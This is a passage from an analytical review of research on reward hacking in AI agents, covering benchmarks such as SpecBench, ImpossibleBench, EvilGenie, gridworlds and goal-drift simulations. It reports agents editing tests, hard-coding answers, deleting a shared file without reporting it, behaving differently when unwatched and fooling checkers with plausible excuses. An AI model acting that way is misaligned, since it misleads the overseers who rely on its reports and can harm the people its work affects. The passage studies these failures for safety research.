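Most of Δ, which Zhao and colleagues call the "reward hacking gap", seems to come from unfinished work. Weaker models had larger gaps because they passed about as many visible tests as stronger models but far fewer hidden ones. This is expected if the gap mainly reflects how much of the job an agent can do, but there would be no obvious reason for it to shrink as general ability rises if it mainly reflected willingness to cheat.

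When Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs, they found few deliberate exploits. More often, agents had built each feature separately, without the shared parts that would let the features work together. One database built this way passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues describe this failure as a natural result of working toward one test at a time, not as deliberate hacking.

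Code can score lower on hidden tests than on visible ones even when nobody is trying to game the tests. Zhao and colleagues ran SpecBench on a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision, using a different test suite. The compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Almost all of the difference came from invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected, which the original suite had never covered. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking too, but it is more simply described as incomplete test coverage.

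When agents were shown tests that combined several features, the gap for one database fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agent had lacked feedback. The gap rose by 25 points for the C compiler and hardly changed for several other programs, so a lack of feedback was not the only problem.

Some agents cheated outright. In one run on the C compiler task, OpenAI's Codex agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" looked up the answers in that table, passing 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search software around the agent selected the table because it had the higher visible score. As in the population-based training that Krueger and colleagues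 studied, selection by score favored behavior that the designers did not want.

An overseer who sees only the visible tests learns less from a perfect score on a large program than from one on a small program, whatever the agent intended. SpecBench is therefore good evidence that length weakens oversight, but poor evidence that length makes agents more inclined to cheat.

SpecBench also includes an earlier study by the same team that kept the tasks fixed and varied how long agents worked on them. Agents tried to speed up small pieces of code for graphics chips. Their score measured the speed of each piece on its own, but the real aim was to train a whole AI model faster. The gap between the success rates on these two measures grew from 26 points after 10 steps to 58 points after 100. Task difficulty can't explain this growth, because the tasks were the same. But the growth may not all come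 from agents exploiting the score, since each step also gave them another chance to find code that happened to score well, and even an honest speedup of one piece may do little for the whole model.

### Projects that take hours

In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 20 much longer tasks, including building a clone of the chat program Slack and rewriting Kubernetes, a large system for managing servers, in another programming language. They estimate that an expert would need 40 to 400 hours for each task, while agents had 2 to 10 hours. Thirteen combinations of model and harness attempted every task five times, making 1,300 runs, and no combination succeeded in more than 30% of its runs.

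A language model helped assign each run a suspicion score, with the same thresholds for attempts and exploits as in *Incident-Arena*. Agents made at least one attempt in 13.8% of runs and submitted work with a deliberate bypass of the tests in 10.2% (132 runs). None of these submissions earned a reward.

Before accepting a task, Desai and colleagues instructed an agent to look for ways to cheat on it, and they fixed the weaknesses it found. They also restricted network access on some tasks and checked for cheating during the runs. Still, the perfect record is partly a product of how they counted, because a bypass that left no trace and set off no alarm would be missing from both the 132 and the successes. They therefore describe their rates as lower bounds.

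The audit found that agents cheat on long tasks, but it included no short tasks for comparison, so it can't show whether length causes the cheating. Comparing its rates with Thaman's, or with METR's figures for cheating on long tasks, would not solve this because the teams count different acts. Attempts to cheat were most common on tasks that involved rebuilding existing software. A finished version of that software already exists, so the opportunity to cheat may matter more than the length of the task.

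In a sample of 526 failed runs, 42% ended with code that did not work and 31% ran out of time, while 15% involved reward hacking. Some agents got stuck and repeated the same tool call, in one case 877 times in a row.

### Ordinary failures on long tasks

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, studied agents' failures on longer tasks using a set of tests called HORIZON. They collected more than 3,100 runs of GPT-5 and Claude 4 models on web, operating-system, robot and database tasks. They measured a task's length by the fewest actions a perfect agent would need, such as eight to find and buy headphones for under $200. They lengthened tasks by inserting steps that no agent could skip or by combining several tasks into one.

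As tasks grew longer, failures of planning and memory became dominant, such as taking steps in the wrong order or forgetting a constraint from earlier in the task. A language model classified the failures, and its labels agreed closely with human labels on a sample of 40 runs. The task length at which agents failed depended on the kind of work. A robot agent that could reliably move one colored cube might fail completely at a task with three steps, while web agents could handle tasks with a similar number of steps.

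Some of these mistakes would look unsafe to an overseer. In one example, an agent filled in a contact form with an invented name and email address, despite instructions not to invent personal information. In another, an agent deleted a database backup before it finished transferring the data. Forgetting and poor planning can therefore increase the number of unsafe acts on long tasks, even if agents are no more inclined to cheat.

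Longer tasks could also make cheating more attractive because honest attempts fail more often. Suppose each step succeeds 98% of the time and the agent can't undo a mistake. It then completes 8 steps in a row about 85% of the time, but 50 steps only 36% of the time. Editing the file that holds the score takes the same few actions however long the task is. This argument extends Thaman's explanation of shortcuts to task length, but HORIZON can't be used to test it because its categories don't include reward hacking.

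### Do longer runs fail at random?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask what kind of error becomes more common as agents think and act for longer. An agent might consistently pursue the wrong goal, or it might be a "hot mess" whose errors serve no goal at all. They run the same model on the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

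Bias is how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much its results differ from run to run. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. At 0, the model makes the same mistakes every time, and at 1, none of its error is consistent.

Suppose two agents repair the shop's website many times, and two tests judge each repair. Agent A always passes the payment test and always fails the refund test. Agent B passes each test half the time, at random. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, both have an average error of 1/2. On a test that an agent passes with probability p, the bias² is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). The averages over the two tests are:

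| | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0% |
| Agent B | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 50% |

On a single pass-or-fail test that an agent passes with probability p, the two parts add up to 1 − p, so the incoherence is p. An agent that passes 95% of the time has an incoherence of 95%. High incoherence can therefore mean that an agent fails only occasionally.

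Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, coding tasks from SWE-bench, and questions about AI safety. Models were more incoherent on tasks where they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Such tasks are also harder, so the researchers split the runs on each task at the median length and compared the two halves. On the science questions and SWE-bench, the longer runs were clearly more incoherent, although they were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

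This comparison controls for the task but not for what happened during the run, and an agent may take longer because something has already gone wrong. When Hägele and colleagues instead increased the amount of reasoning through the models' settings, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. They suggest that a larger reasoning budget lets a model go back and correct mistakes. This result is evidence against the idea that longer reasoning in itself makes errors less consistent. Averaging several answers also reduced variance, but an agent usually can't do this with actions in the world because it can't return to the starting point and try again.

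Larger models were not consistently more coherent. In the Qwen3 family, incoherence fell with model size on easy questions and rose on the hardest ones, though the rise was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an optimizer, a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. They found that bias fell faster than variance as the networks grew. They conclude that future failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

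One objection to that conclusion is that a consistent error may not come from a wrong goal. Agent A may fail the refund test only because it has no access to the refund records. Results can also vary from run to run when the goal stays the same. For example, an agent that always aims for the highest score might do honest work when it sees no loophole and cheat when it finds one. Splitting errors into consistent and inconsistent ones also doesn't separate random error from goal drift, which is a change of goal during a run.

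In SWE-Marathon, GPT-5.5 submitted a bypass in 26% of its runs. If it were equally likely to do so on every task, and each bypass counted as an error, its error-incoherence would be 74%. A developer would still have good reason to describe the model as prone to cheating. Its actual error-incoherence would be lower because bypass attempts were concentrated in certain tasks.

The study also largely leaves out reward hacking, so its results don't contradict Thaman's or SWE-Marathon's. Its coding measure counts passing the tests as correct, so an agent that fooled the tests would be recorded as making no error. Hägele and colleagues say they don't think their tasks had badly specified goals to any meaningful degree. They worry that where goals are badly specified, the resulting bias could come to dominate as models improve, and they call for more research on reward hacking.

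### Differences between models

Thaman's models are now old, and newer ones differ greatly. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company launched in December 2026, includes a reward-hacking test of 20 models. A model's rate is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that cheating here includes tampering with the score, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and did not report the deletion.

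Gray Swan found cheating rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal reports the highest rate, 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. All the models faced the same set of scenarios, so the 62-point spread can't be due to differences in the test. The figures don't show which features of a scenario lead to cheating, or whether models cheat more in longer scenarios.

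SWE-Marathon also found large differences between models. Among models with 200 runs each, the share of runs with a submitted bypass ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 26.0% for GPT-5.5. The harness may matter too. Reward hacking accounted for 57% of GPT-5.5's analyzed failures with the Terminus 2 harness and 24% with OpenAI's Codex.

These ranges overstate the importance of models relative to environments, because they compare the most extreme models in a group, whereas an environment effect is usually an average over models. The standard deviation, which measures how far a typical model is from the average, gives a fairer comparison. In Thaman's data, the standard deviation of the 13 models' exploit rates on the standard tasks is just under 5 points, about the same as the average effect of harder tasks and slightly less than the effect of hardening. The environment therefore mattered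 about as much in that benchmark as the choice between typical models.

Instructions can have an even larger effect. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three sets of instructions. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest set, which listed forbidden behaviors and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. But four models cheated more under stricter instructions. Models that still cheated relied less on web searches and more on probing the test system.

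The effect of a change therefore depends on the model. Harder tasks also affected models differently, raising R1-Zero's exploit rate seven times as much as Claude Opus 4.5's. The choice of model can matter more than task difficulty. DeepSeek-V3 had a lower exploit rate on the hard tasks (3.9%) than R1-Zero had on the standard ones (13.9%).

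## Tests that change what agents and their checkers can see

Visibility may explain part of the apparent effect of length in Thaman's task chains. A more direct test of visibility keeps the task the same and changes only what the agent or its checker can see.

### Coding tasks that no honest program can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters the tests in existing programming tasks so that they contradict the written specification. In the "one-off" version, one test expects a wrong answer, such as 3 when the specification implies 2. In the "conflicting" version, the correct test remains, and a second test expects a different answer for the same input. The instructions tell the agent to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop if it finds a faulty one. An agent can pass only by violating the specification, so its cheating rate is the share of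 tasks it passes.

The benchmark has 103 short programming problems and 349 software tasks from SWE-bench, each in both versions. A language model wrote the altered tests. For the software tasks, Zhong and colleagues discarded any altered tests that the original fix or the unrepaired program could pass.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off software tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off short problems. Some agents edited the tests despite the ban. Others wrote code that detected a particular test or gave different answers to the same input. Honest confusion may explain part of the gap between the two software versions, because an agent can mistake a single wrong test for a correction to the specification, but two contradictory tests can't both be right.

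### Open, read-only and hidden tests

By default, agents could read and change the tests. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, the cheating rate on the software tasks fell to nearly zero. Much of this drop follows from the design, because an agent is unlikely to produce the wrong answer a test expects if it can't see the test. The rate also leaves out failed attempts to cheat. The result shows that hiding tests removes an opportunity to cheat, as hardening did in Thaman's benchmark, but not that it makes agents more honest.

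Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them, but agents could still tailor their code to the tests. How much this helped depended on how a model cheated. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, so the restriction was particularly effective against Claude Opus 4.1. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 used a wider mix of methods. A version of *ImpossibleBench* submitted to a 2026 conference adds that, given these differences, scale alone is unlikely to explain cheating, but the experiments do not identify what causes it.

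Hiding the tests also lowered agents' scores on the original, solvable tasks, while giving agents read-only access to the tests restored those scores. One likely reason is that some SWE-bench tests require details that the task never mentions. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* cites tests that import a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description doesn't name. An agent that can't see those tests may fix the problem correctly and still fail, so visible tests can help agents do the task as well as cheat.

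### Feedback, instructions and a way out

Zhong and colleagues also varied how much feedback agents got after failing. In the main experiments, an agent could submit up to ten times and learned after each attempt which tests had failed. Compared with allowing only one submission, this raised the average cheating rate on conflicting software tasks by 5 percentage points and the honest success rate on the original tasks from 80% to 83%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback, because agents with more feedback also had more attempts.

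Changes to the instructions had effects ranging from 5 to 91 points. The table shows results on conflicting tasks.

| What changed | Model and tasks | Cheating rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated submissions with feedback instead of one submission | Average of the models, software tasks | 33% → 38% | +5 points |
| Looser instructions instead of strict ones | Claude Opus 4.1, software tasks | 50% → 55% | +5 points |
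| Looser instructions instead of strict ones | GPT-5, software tasks | 54% → 66% | +12 points |
| An option to stop and ask for a human | GPT-5, software tasks | 54% → 9% | −45 points |
| Strictest instructions instead of loosest | GPT-5, short problems | 92% → 1% | −91 points |

The loosest instructions told the agent to follow the specification and pass all the tests, which is impossible when the two conflict. GPT-5 and o3 still cheated on more than 85% of the short problems when the instructions didn't require passing the tests. Cheating fell sharply only when the instructions told the agent what to do about a faulty test. Under the strictest version, which told the agent to stop and explain the fault, o3 still cheated on 33% of the problems.

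Letting agents end the run by asking for human help worked in a similar way. It cut o3's cheating rate from 49% to 12% but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. An agent that keeps receiving failure messages may cheat because it has no approved way to give up. A test without this option could therefore overstate how often the agent would cheat in a workplace where it can ask for help.

Models cheated more on the impossible versions of easier software tasks, whereas Thaman found the opposite effect of difficulty. Zhong and colleagues suggest that on a hard task an agent needs time to understand the code even to cheat. In Thaman's tasks, copying an answer file stayed easy, so the effect of difficulty may depend on whether the shortcut also gets harder.

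### Hidden tests as a way to catch cheating

Most problems in the *EvilGenie* benchmark can be solved without cheating. Agents can read and edit a file of tests, but each problem also has up to ten hidden tests. Agents don't know the hidden tests exist, so these tests can only detect cheating, not deter it.

Clear cases of reward hacking were rare on the 145 unambiguous problems. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5 hard-coded answers or tampered with the tests on 0.7% of them, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 on 2.1%, and Google's Gemini CLI on 0.7%. Of the nine ambiguous problems, Codex hard-coded answers to four, Claude Code to three, and Gemini CLI to two.

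*EvilGenie* compares its ambiguous problems with the impossible short problems in *ImpossibleBench*, where GPT-5 cheated about 0% of the time and Sonnet 4 about 5% with similar tools. *EvilGenie* suggests that models are more willing to hard-code a correct answer that the tests happen to require than an incorrect one. The strict instructions in *ImpossibleBench* probably also contributed, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

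The hidden tests did not reliably detect reward hacking. Across the three agents, 14 submissions passed every visible test but failed at least one hidden test. Seven were reward hacks, three used rough methods that could not solve the problem in general, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three other rough solutions passed all the tests, including the hidden ones. Some agents also hard-coded answers but still failed the visible tests. A benchmark that counts only passing submissions, as *ImpossibleBench* does, would miss those attempts.

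### A supervisor who is sometimes absent

*AI Safety Gridworlds* includes a test of whether an agent behaves differently when nobody is watching. Leike and colleagues gave each of the paper's small grid worlds a reward that the agent receives and a hidden one that measures how well the agent does what the designers wanted.

In the Absent Supervisor world, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step. A short route crosses a marked tile, and a longer route avoids it. In a random half of episodes, a supervisor is present and the agent loses 30 points for crossing the tile. In the other half, there is no supervisor and no penalty for crossing. The agent can see whether the supervisor is there. The hidden reward subtracts 30 for crossing in either case, because the designers want the agent to take the long route every time.

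Leike and colleagues trained two standard learning algorithms in their worlds. Both learned to maximize the observed reward quite well but did poorly on the hidden reward where the two rewards differed. Leike and colleagues expected this, since nothing in either algorithm would lead it to pursue a reward it never received.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted these worlds to text and tested four language models without further training. In Absent Supervisor, GPT-5-mini averaged an observed reward of 28.09 and a hidden reward of 13.39. The other three models had similar gaps between the two rewards. All four preferred the short route whether or not the supervisor was present.

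GPT-5-mini's observed reward exceeded its hidden reward by 14.7 points, which is close to the gap expected from an agent that always crosses the tile. Such an agent avoids the 30-point penalty in the half of episodes when the supervisor is absent, so its observed reward is 15 points higher than its hidden reward on average. An agent that exploited the supervisor's absence would cross only when unwatched, and would earn a higher observed reward than GPT-5-mini did. The gap is therefore not evidence that the models behaved worse when unwatched.

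### What the models were not told

Çağatan and Zhao's prompt gave the model the grid, its own symbol, the four possible moves and a short history of recent steps. They left out any mention of a goal or reward so that models would not recognize a well-known safety test and imitate the expected behavior. But GPT-5-mini then had no clear way to know that crossing the tile carried a penalty or that the supervisor's presence mattered, so it is hard to attribute reward hacking to the model.

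Çağatan and Zhao tested this objection in a second world, Boat Race. The agent earns 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile in the right direction, while the hidden reward measures progress around the track. Moving back and forth over one arrow earns as much observed reward as completing laps, and GPT-5-mini ended up repeating such a loop. When they told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its hidden reward rose from −9.06 to 21.96.

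The paper concludes that the missing goal is not the main cause, because a related model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, reached 48.42 without being told the goal. But that compares two different models. For the same model, stating the goal raised the hidden reward by 31 points and the observed reward from −19.94 to 6.82. A successful reward hacker should have a high observed reward even before the goal was stated, so the model's earlier behavior looks more like confusion than reward hacking.

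Confusion can also make a model look safe. In the off-switch world, the route to the goal passes through a tile that has a 50% chance of stopping the agent for the rest of the episode. The agent can prevent this by taking a detour to press a button. The hidden reward counts only episodes without an interruption, so an agent gains nothing on that measure by pressing the button. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.27, close to the maximum. In its reasoning, it mistook the shutdown tile, marked "I", for an item to collect, and when the tile stopped it, it concluded that the item "must have been picked up". Because the high score came from this mistake, it doesn't show that the model would accept shutdown if it understood the tile.

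### Training under a visible supervisor

Training gives a better test of reward hacking because the reward affects what the model does even if the prompt never mentions it. Çağatan and Zhao trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. Before training, the models mostly ran out of steps in Absent Supervisor before reaching the goal, and their observed and hidden rewards differed by at most 6 points. After training, the gap was about 15 points for the successful 7-billion-parameter runs and for the 14-billion-parameter model.

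In two of three runs, training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's hidden reward from −56 to about 10 and its observed reward from −50 to about 25, so the gap widened even though both rewards rose. The untrained model could barely navigate the grid, so it had little opportunity to exploit the supervisor's absence.

The largest model ended with an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden reward of about 25, which suggests that it learned to avoid the tile mainly when the supervisor was there to penalize it. An agent that always crosses the tile can't average more than 35, since it earns at most 50 for the goal and loses an average of 15 in penalties. To reach 40, the model must have avoided the tile in many watched episodes. The gap of 15 between its observed and hidden rewards suggests that it still crossed when unwatched. These figures are approximate, and Çağatan and Zhao stopped this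 training before it had fully settled.

Çağatan and Zhao attribute the failures to poor exploration, meaning the models settled on a high-reward strategy before discovering the safe one. They tried prompts that encouraged exploration, a method that assigned credit to individual steps, and a history of ten recent steps instead of two. None of these changed the outcome. Better exploration would not be expected to solve the problem in Absent Supervisor, because crossing the tile when unwatched earns the most observed reward.

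### Training without oversight

Agents might also learn habits in unsupervised tasks that carry over to supervised ones. Researchers tested this in a fine-tuning experiment with GPT-4.1 on thousands of artificial tasks. Each prompt explained how the agent would earn its reward and clearly prohibited a form of misconduct that would increase it. Some tasks had no check for misconduct, while in others the agent would lose reward unless it evaded one.

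The researchers trained the model on about 750 example answers that earned the highest reward, some of them through misconduct. All came from tasks with no oversight and only minor potential harm. They then tested the model on tasks where reward hacking required causing serious harm and evading oversight. The share of these tasks on which it successfully hacked the reward rose from 23% to 50%. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini showed no significant increase.

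The experiment shows that reward hacking learned without oversight can lead to evasion that the training examples never demonstrated. It doesn't show that the absence of oversight caused the increase, because the examples also taught the model to reward hack. Comparing this model with one trained on honest answers to the same unsupervised tasks would help separate the two effects. In another version, half of the training tasks included oversight, and some of the examples demonstrated evasion. The rate on serious-harm tasks with oversight rose even more in that version, from 28% to 78%.

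The result may not apply to ordinary training. The model learned by imitating prepared answers rather than from its own attempts, all the tasks had a similar format, and the prompts made the opportunity to cheat unusually obvious. Still, a developer who leaves minor reward hacks uncorrected during training can't assume that later oversight will contain the behavior.

### When a model recognizes a test

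Cohen's concern that capable agents may behave well only in tests they recognize applies to all of these experiments. In the tests on artificial tasks, the researchers read samples of the reasoning that three models from 2025 wrote. Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified the task as an alignment test in 10 of 15 samples, Gemini 3 Pro in 8 of 15, and GPT-4.1 in 4 of 25.

Not every model that recognized a test behaved well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 successfully reward hacked on fewer than 10% of the tasks that required serious harm and evasion, while Gemini 3 Pro did so on more than half. Sonnet 4.5 tended to stress acting ethically. Gemini often reasoned that simulated harm didn't matter and that the goal was to get the highest reward. The belief that a scenario is simulated could therefore make a test understate one model's misconduct and overstate another's.

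These samples are small, and the two models differ in many other ways. A model may also recognize a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. To measure the effect of recognition, researchers would need to compare the same model's behavior on the same task with and without signs of a test.

### Hiding the checker or hiding the work

The Absent Supervisor world can illustrate how much an agent's behavior depends on who loses information. If the supervisor is still present half the time but the agent can't tell when, crossing the tile carries an expected penalty of 15 points. Taking the detour loses less than 10, because the safe route still earns about 40 of the 50 points. An agent that maximizes its reward would therefore always take the detour. Leike and colleagues suggest random inspections for this reason.

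If the agent can see the supervisor but the supervisor can't see the tile, crossing never brings a penalty. The same agent would then have no reason to behave well and would always cross. Hiding the supervisor from the agent, by contrast, removes its reason to misbehave. Deceptive inflation, in which training favors work that looks better than it is, also depends on the overseer being unable to see everything.

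A checker that sees all of an agent's work can still miss misconduct. Zhong and colleagues gave two Claude models complete records of cheating runs and asked them to judge whether the agent had cheated. The checkers caught 86% to 89% of cheating on short problems. On the larger software tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% and Claude Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%. In some missed cases, the agent had given a plausible engineering reason for violating the specification, and the checker accepted it.

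## Tests in which goals, memories or teammates change over time

Many tests of language-model agents fix the agent's goal, give it an empty memory and let it work alone. An agent in real use may get complaints from customers, carry over notes from last month's jobs and read code that other agents wrote. The effects of such changes are hard to isolate. An agent that receives a new demand at step 50 has also read 50 steps of text, so the experimenter needs a comparison run with the same amount of text but no new demand.

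### Competing goals

Goal drift is a gradual departure from the goal in an agent's instructions. It differs from goal misgeneralization, in which the agent learns the wrong goal during training. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) measured drift in a stock-trading simulation. A language model manages a fund one quarter at a time, using tools to buy and sell stocks. Its system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of its context, tells it either to maximize profit or to minimize the emissions of the companies it invests in. Each stock serves only one of these goals, so the experimenters can judge the agent by its trades without relying on its own account.

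They compared each test run with an undisturbed baseline run and computed two scores:

GD_actions = max(0, φ_b − φ_e)

GD_inaction = max(0, ψ_e − ψ_b)

Here φ is the share of the available budget that the agent invests in stocks that fit its goal, and ψ is the share of its final portfolio in stocks that fit the competing goal. The subscripts b and e stand for the baseline and the test run. If an agent invests 80% of its budget correctly in the baseline and 60% in the test, its score for actions is 0.2. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

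In one experiment, the agents faced 30 quarters of pressure, such as emails from unhappy clients and news of rivals' success, but were never directly told to change goals. When the system prompt only stated the goal, four models from 2024 had action scores of 0.51 to 0.93 with the profit goal and 0.25 to 0.37 with the emissions goal. Telling them to pursue only the stated goal and ignore the other nearly eliminated the drift. Much of the drift may therefore have come from an unclear instruction. A human fund manager would also take a pension client's complaint seriously unless told not to.

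A second experiment tests behavior closer to power-seeking. The agent first had to make money as a means to an end, then switch to cutting emissions once the fund reached a set size. An agent that kept accumulating money after that point would be pursuing resources beyond what the task required. Arike and colleagues varied the length of the first phase, up to 64 quarters, but kept the switch itself the same and always gave the agent 10 quarters after it.

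All four models drifted more after a longer first phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored zero for drift through actions in all 240 of its runs, the longest of which exceeded 100,000 tokens (word fragments). It did sometimes fail to sell a few old holdings. The other models also failed more often through inaction, and tended to keep high-emission stocks that the system prompt had told them to sell.

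A longer first phase adds both text and examples of the agent pursuing profit. To separate the two effects, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift was much lower and rose only slightly with length, except for Claude 3.5 Haiku's failures to sell. They then kept the other messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings. This time, drift rose with the number of random strings.

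These results suggest that agents drift mainly by imitating their earlier behavior. Arike and colleagues call the evidence suggestive, because most of the correlations between this test and the original drift were not statistically significant. An agent that imitates nonsense also can't use its tools, so it gets the maximum score regardless of its goal.

### Inherited drift

Newer models resist this kind of pressure much better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) put models such as GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash through 30 quarters of pressure with the profit goal and found almost no drift, except in the older GPT-4o mini.

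Each model then took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had held to the goal on their own, continued in the wrong direction. Models that reason before answering resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the stated goal. When the models took over a run with a goal switch after 32 quarters, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within 10 quarters.

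The portfolio, rather than the record, may have caused some of this. The drift score here is roughly the share of the fund in the wrong stocks, so a new agent that invests all new money correctly still gets a bad score until it sells what it inherited. In the goal-switching test, many models invested new money correctly but kept the wrong stocks they already held. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the system prompt told agents to use their whole budget, including current holdings. With a less explicit prompt, GPT-5-mini also failed to return fully to its goal. Giving a new agent the same portfolio without the record would show how much of the effect comes from imitation.

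Models recovered better in a simulated emergency room, where they had to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones while messages and patient deaths pushed them to treat the sickest first. Menon and colleagues suggest that this task is simpler. An agent can also reorder the whole queue at once, whereas a fund manager has to sell assets first. Drift isn't always unsafe, since many people would prefer an agent that departed from this instruction.

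### How past mistakes lead to new ones

A simpler experiment may help explain inherited drift. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary of five-letter words, each with a number. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but their accuracy per turn fell as the task went on.

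To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong. At turn 100, models were less accurate when a history of the same length contained more errors, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after a correct history but still got worse after one with errors. Increasing model size therefore reduced the effect of length but not that of earlier mistakes.

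Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on did not make more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The software removed their reasoning from previous turns, and they did not refer back to their earlier answers. Deleting the history of earlier turns also helped models without reasoning.

Arithmetic mistakes are not unsafe behavior, but the same process could plausibly sustain drift or cheating. If it does, the number of bad examples in an agent's context should matter more than the number of steps it has taken. That would also fit the results of the text games in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, where a model that had cheated once almost always cheated again. But reasoning doesn't seem to fully solve the problem. In the trading simulation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually recognized the right goal after taking over from GPT-4o mini but still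 had trouble pursuing it.

### Agents that change themselves

Some agents save lessons from earlier tasks, write tools for later use, revise their own workflow or retrain their own model. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested all of these and found that safety often declined. Most of the tests measured refusals of harmful requests, and only one was about reward hacking.

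In one test, agents faced 40 situations in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, with a memory of past actions and the ratings they had earned. Agents could learn shortcuts from this memory. For example, a service agent could learn that refunds bring high ratings and offer one to a customer who had not asked for it. Models including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took actions that had earned good ratings but hurt the user or the business in more than 60% of cases. Without the memory, the rate was zero.

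This is reward hacking, with ratings as the proxy. But Shao and colleagues wrote the memories by hand, so the test shows that agents will follow a misleading record but doesn't measure how often ordinary work produces one. A control with equally long but harmless memories would have shown whether the misleading ratings caused the unsafe behavior. Telling agents to treat memories as references rather than rules reduced the average rate from 71.8% to 51.4%.

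In a separate simulation, an agent built its own memory over 100 rounds of customer service. Its behavior was stable until round 60 and then suddenly got worse. According to the logs, it had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. That event seems to have mattered more than the number of rounds, though the size of the change is uncertain because each measurement used only ten test questions.

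A coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before it had any memories, and 54.4% after three rounds of collecting strategies from ordinary programming tasks. The share of requests for which it successfully produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In another experiment, software searched for a workflow that would score better on programming tasks, and the refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The chosen workflow wrote three answers and combined them, sometimes favoring the most detailed answer even when it was the most harmful.

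### Memory or just more text?

An agent with memories has a longer prompt, and the added length could itself weaken refusals. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026). Their agents collected experience only from harmless web and household tasks, and the underlying models never changed. The experimenters then gave the agents harmful requests. As a control, they replaced the memories with an equal amount of extra detail in the system instructions.

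The table shows the share of harmful browser tasks that agents carried out.

| Model | Before collecting experience | With memories | With equally long instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Memories raised the rate by about 12 points on average, and the extra instructions raised it by less than 2, so the content of the memories mattered far more than the length of the prompt. Zhao and colleagues explain that memories of harmless tasks are examples of getting things done, which makes agents more likely to act when they should refuse. Giving agents more memories at a time made the effect stronger.

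The experimenters also tested household agents every 20 steps as the agents gathered experience. The rate of harmful actions rose early and never returned to its starting level. In runs of more than 800 steps, safety kept declining. These tests measure the effect of accumulating experience, not of time alone. The length control makes it unlikely that longer prompts explain the results.

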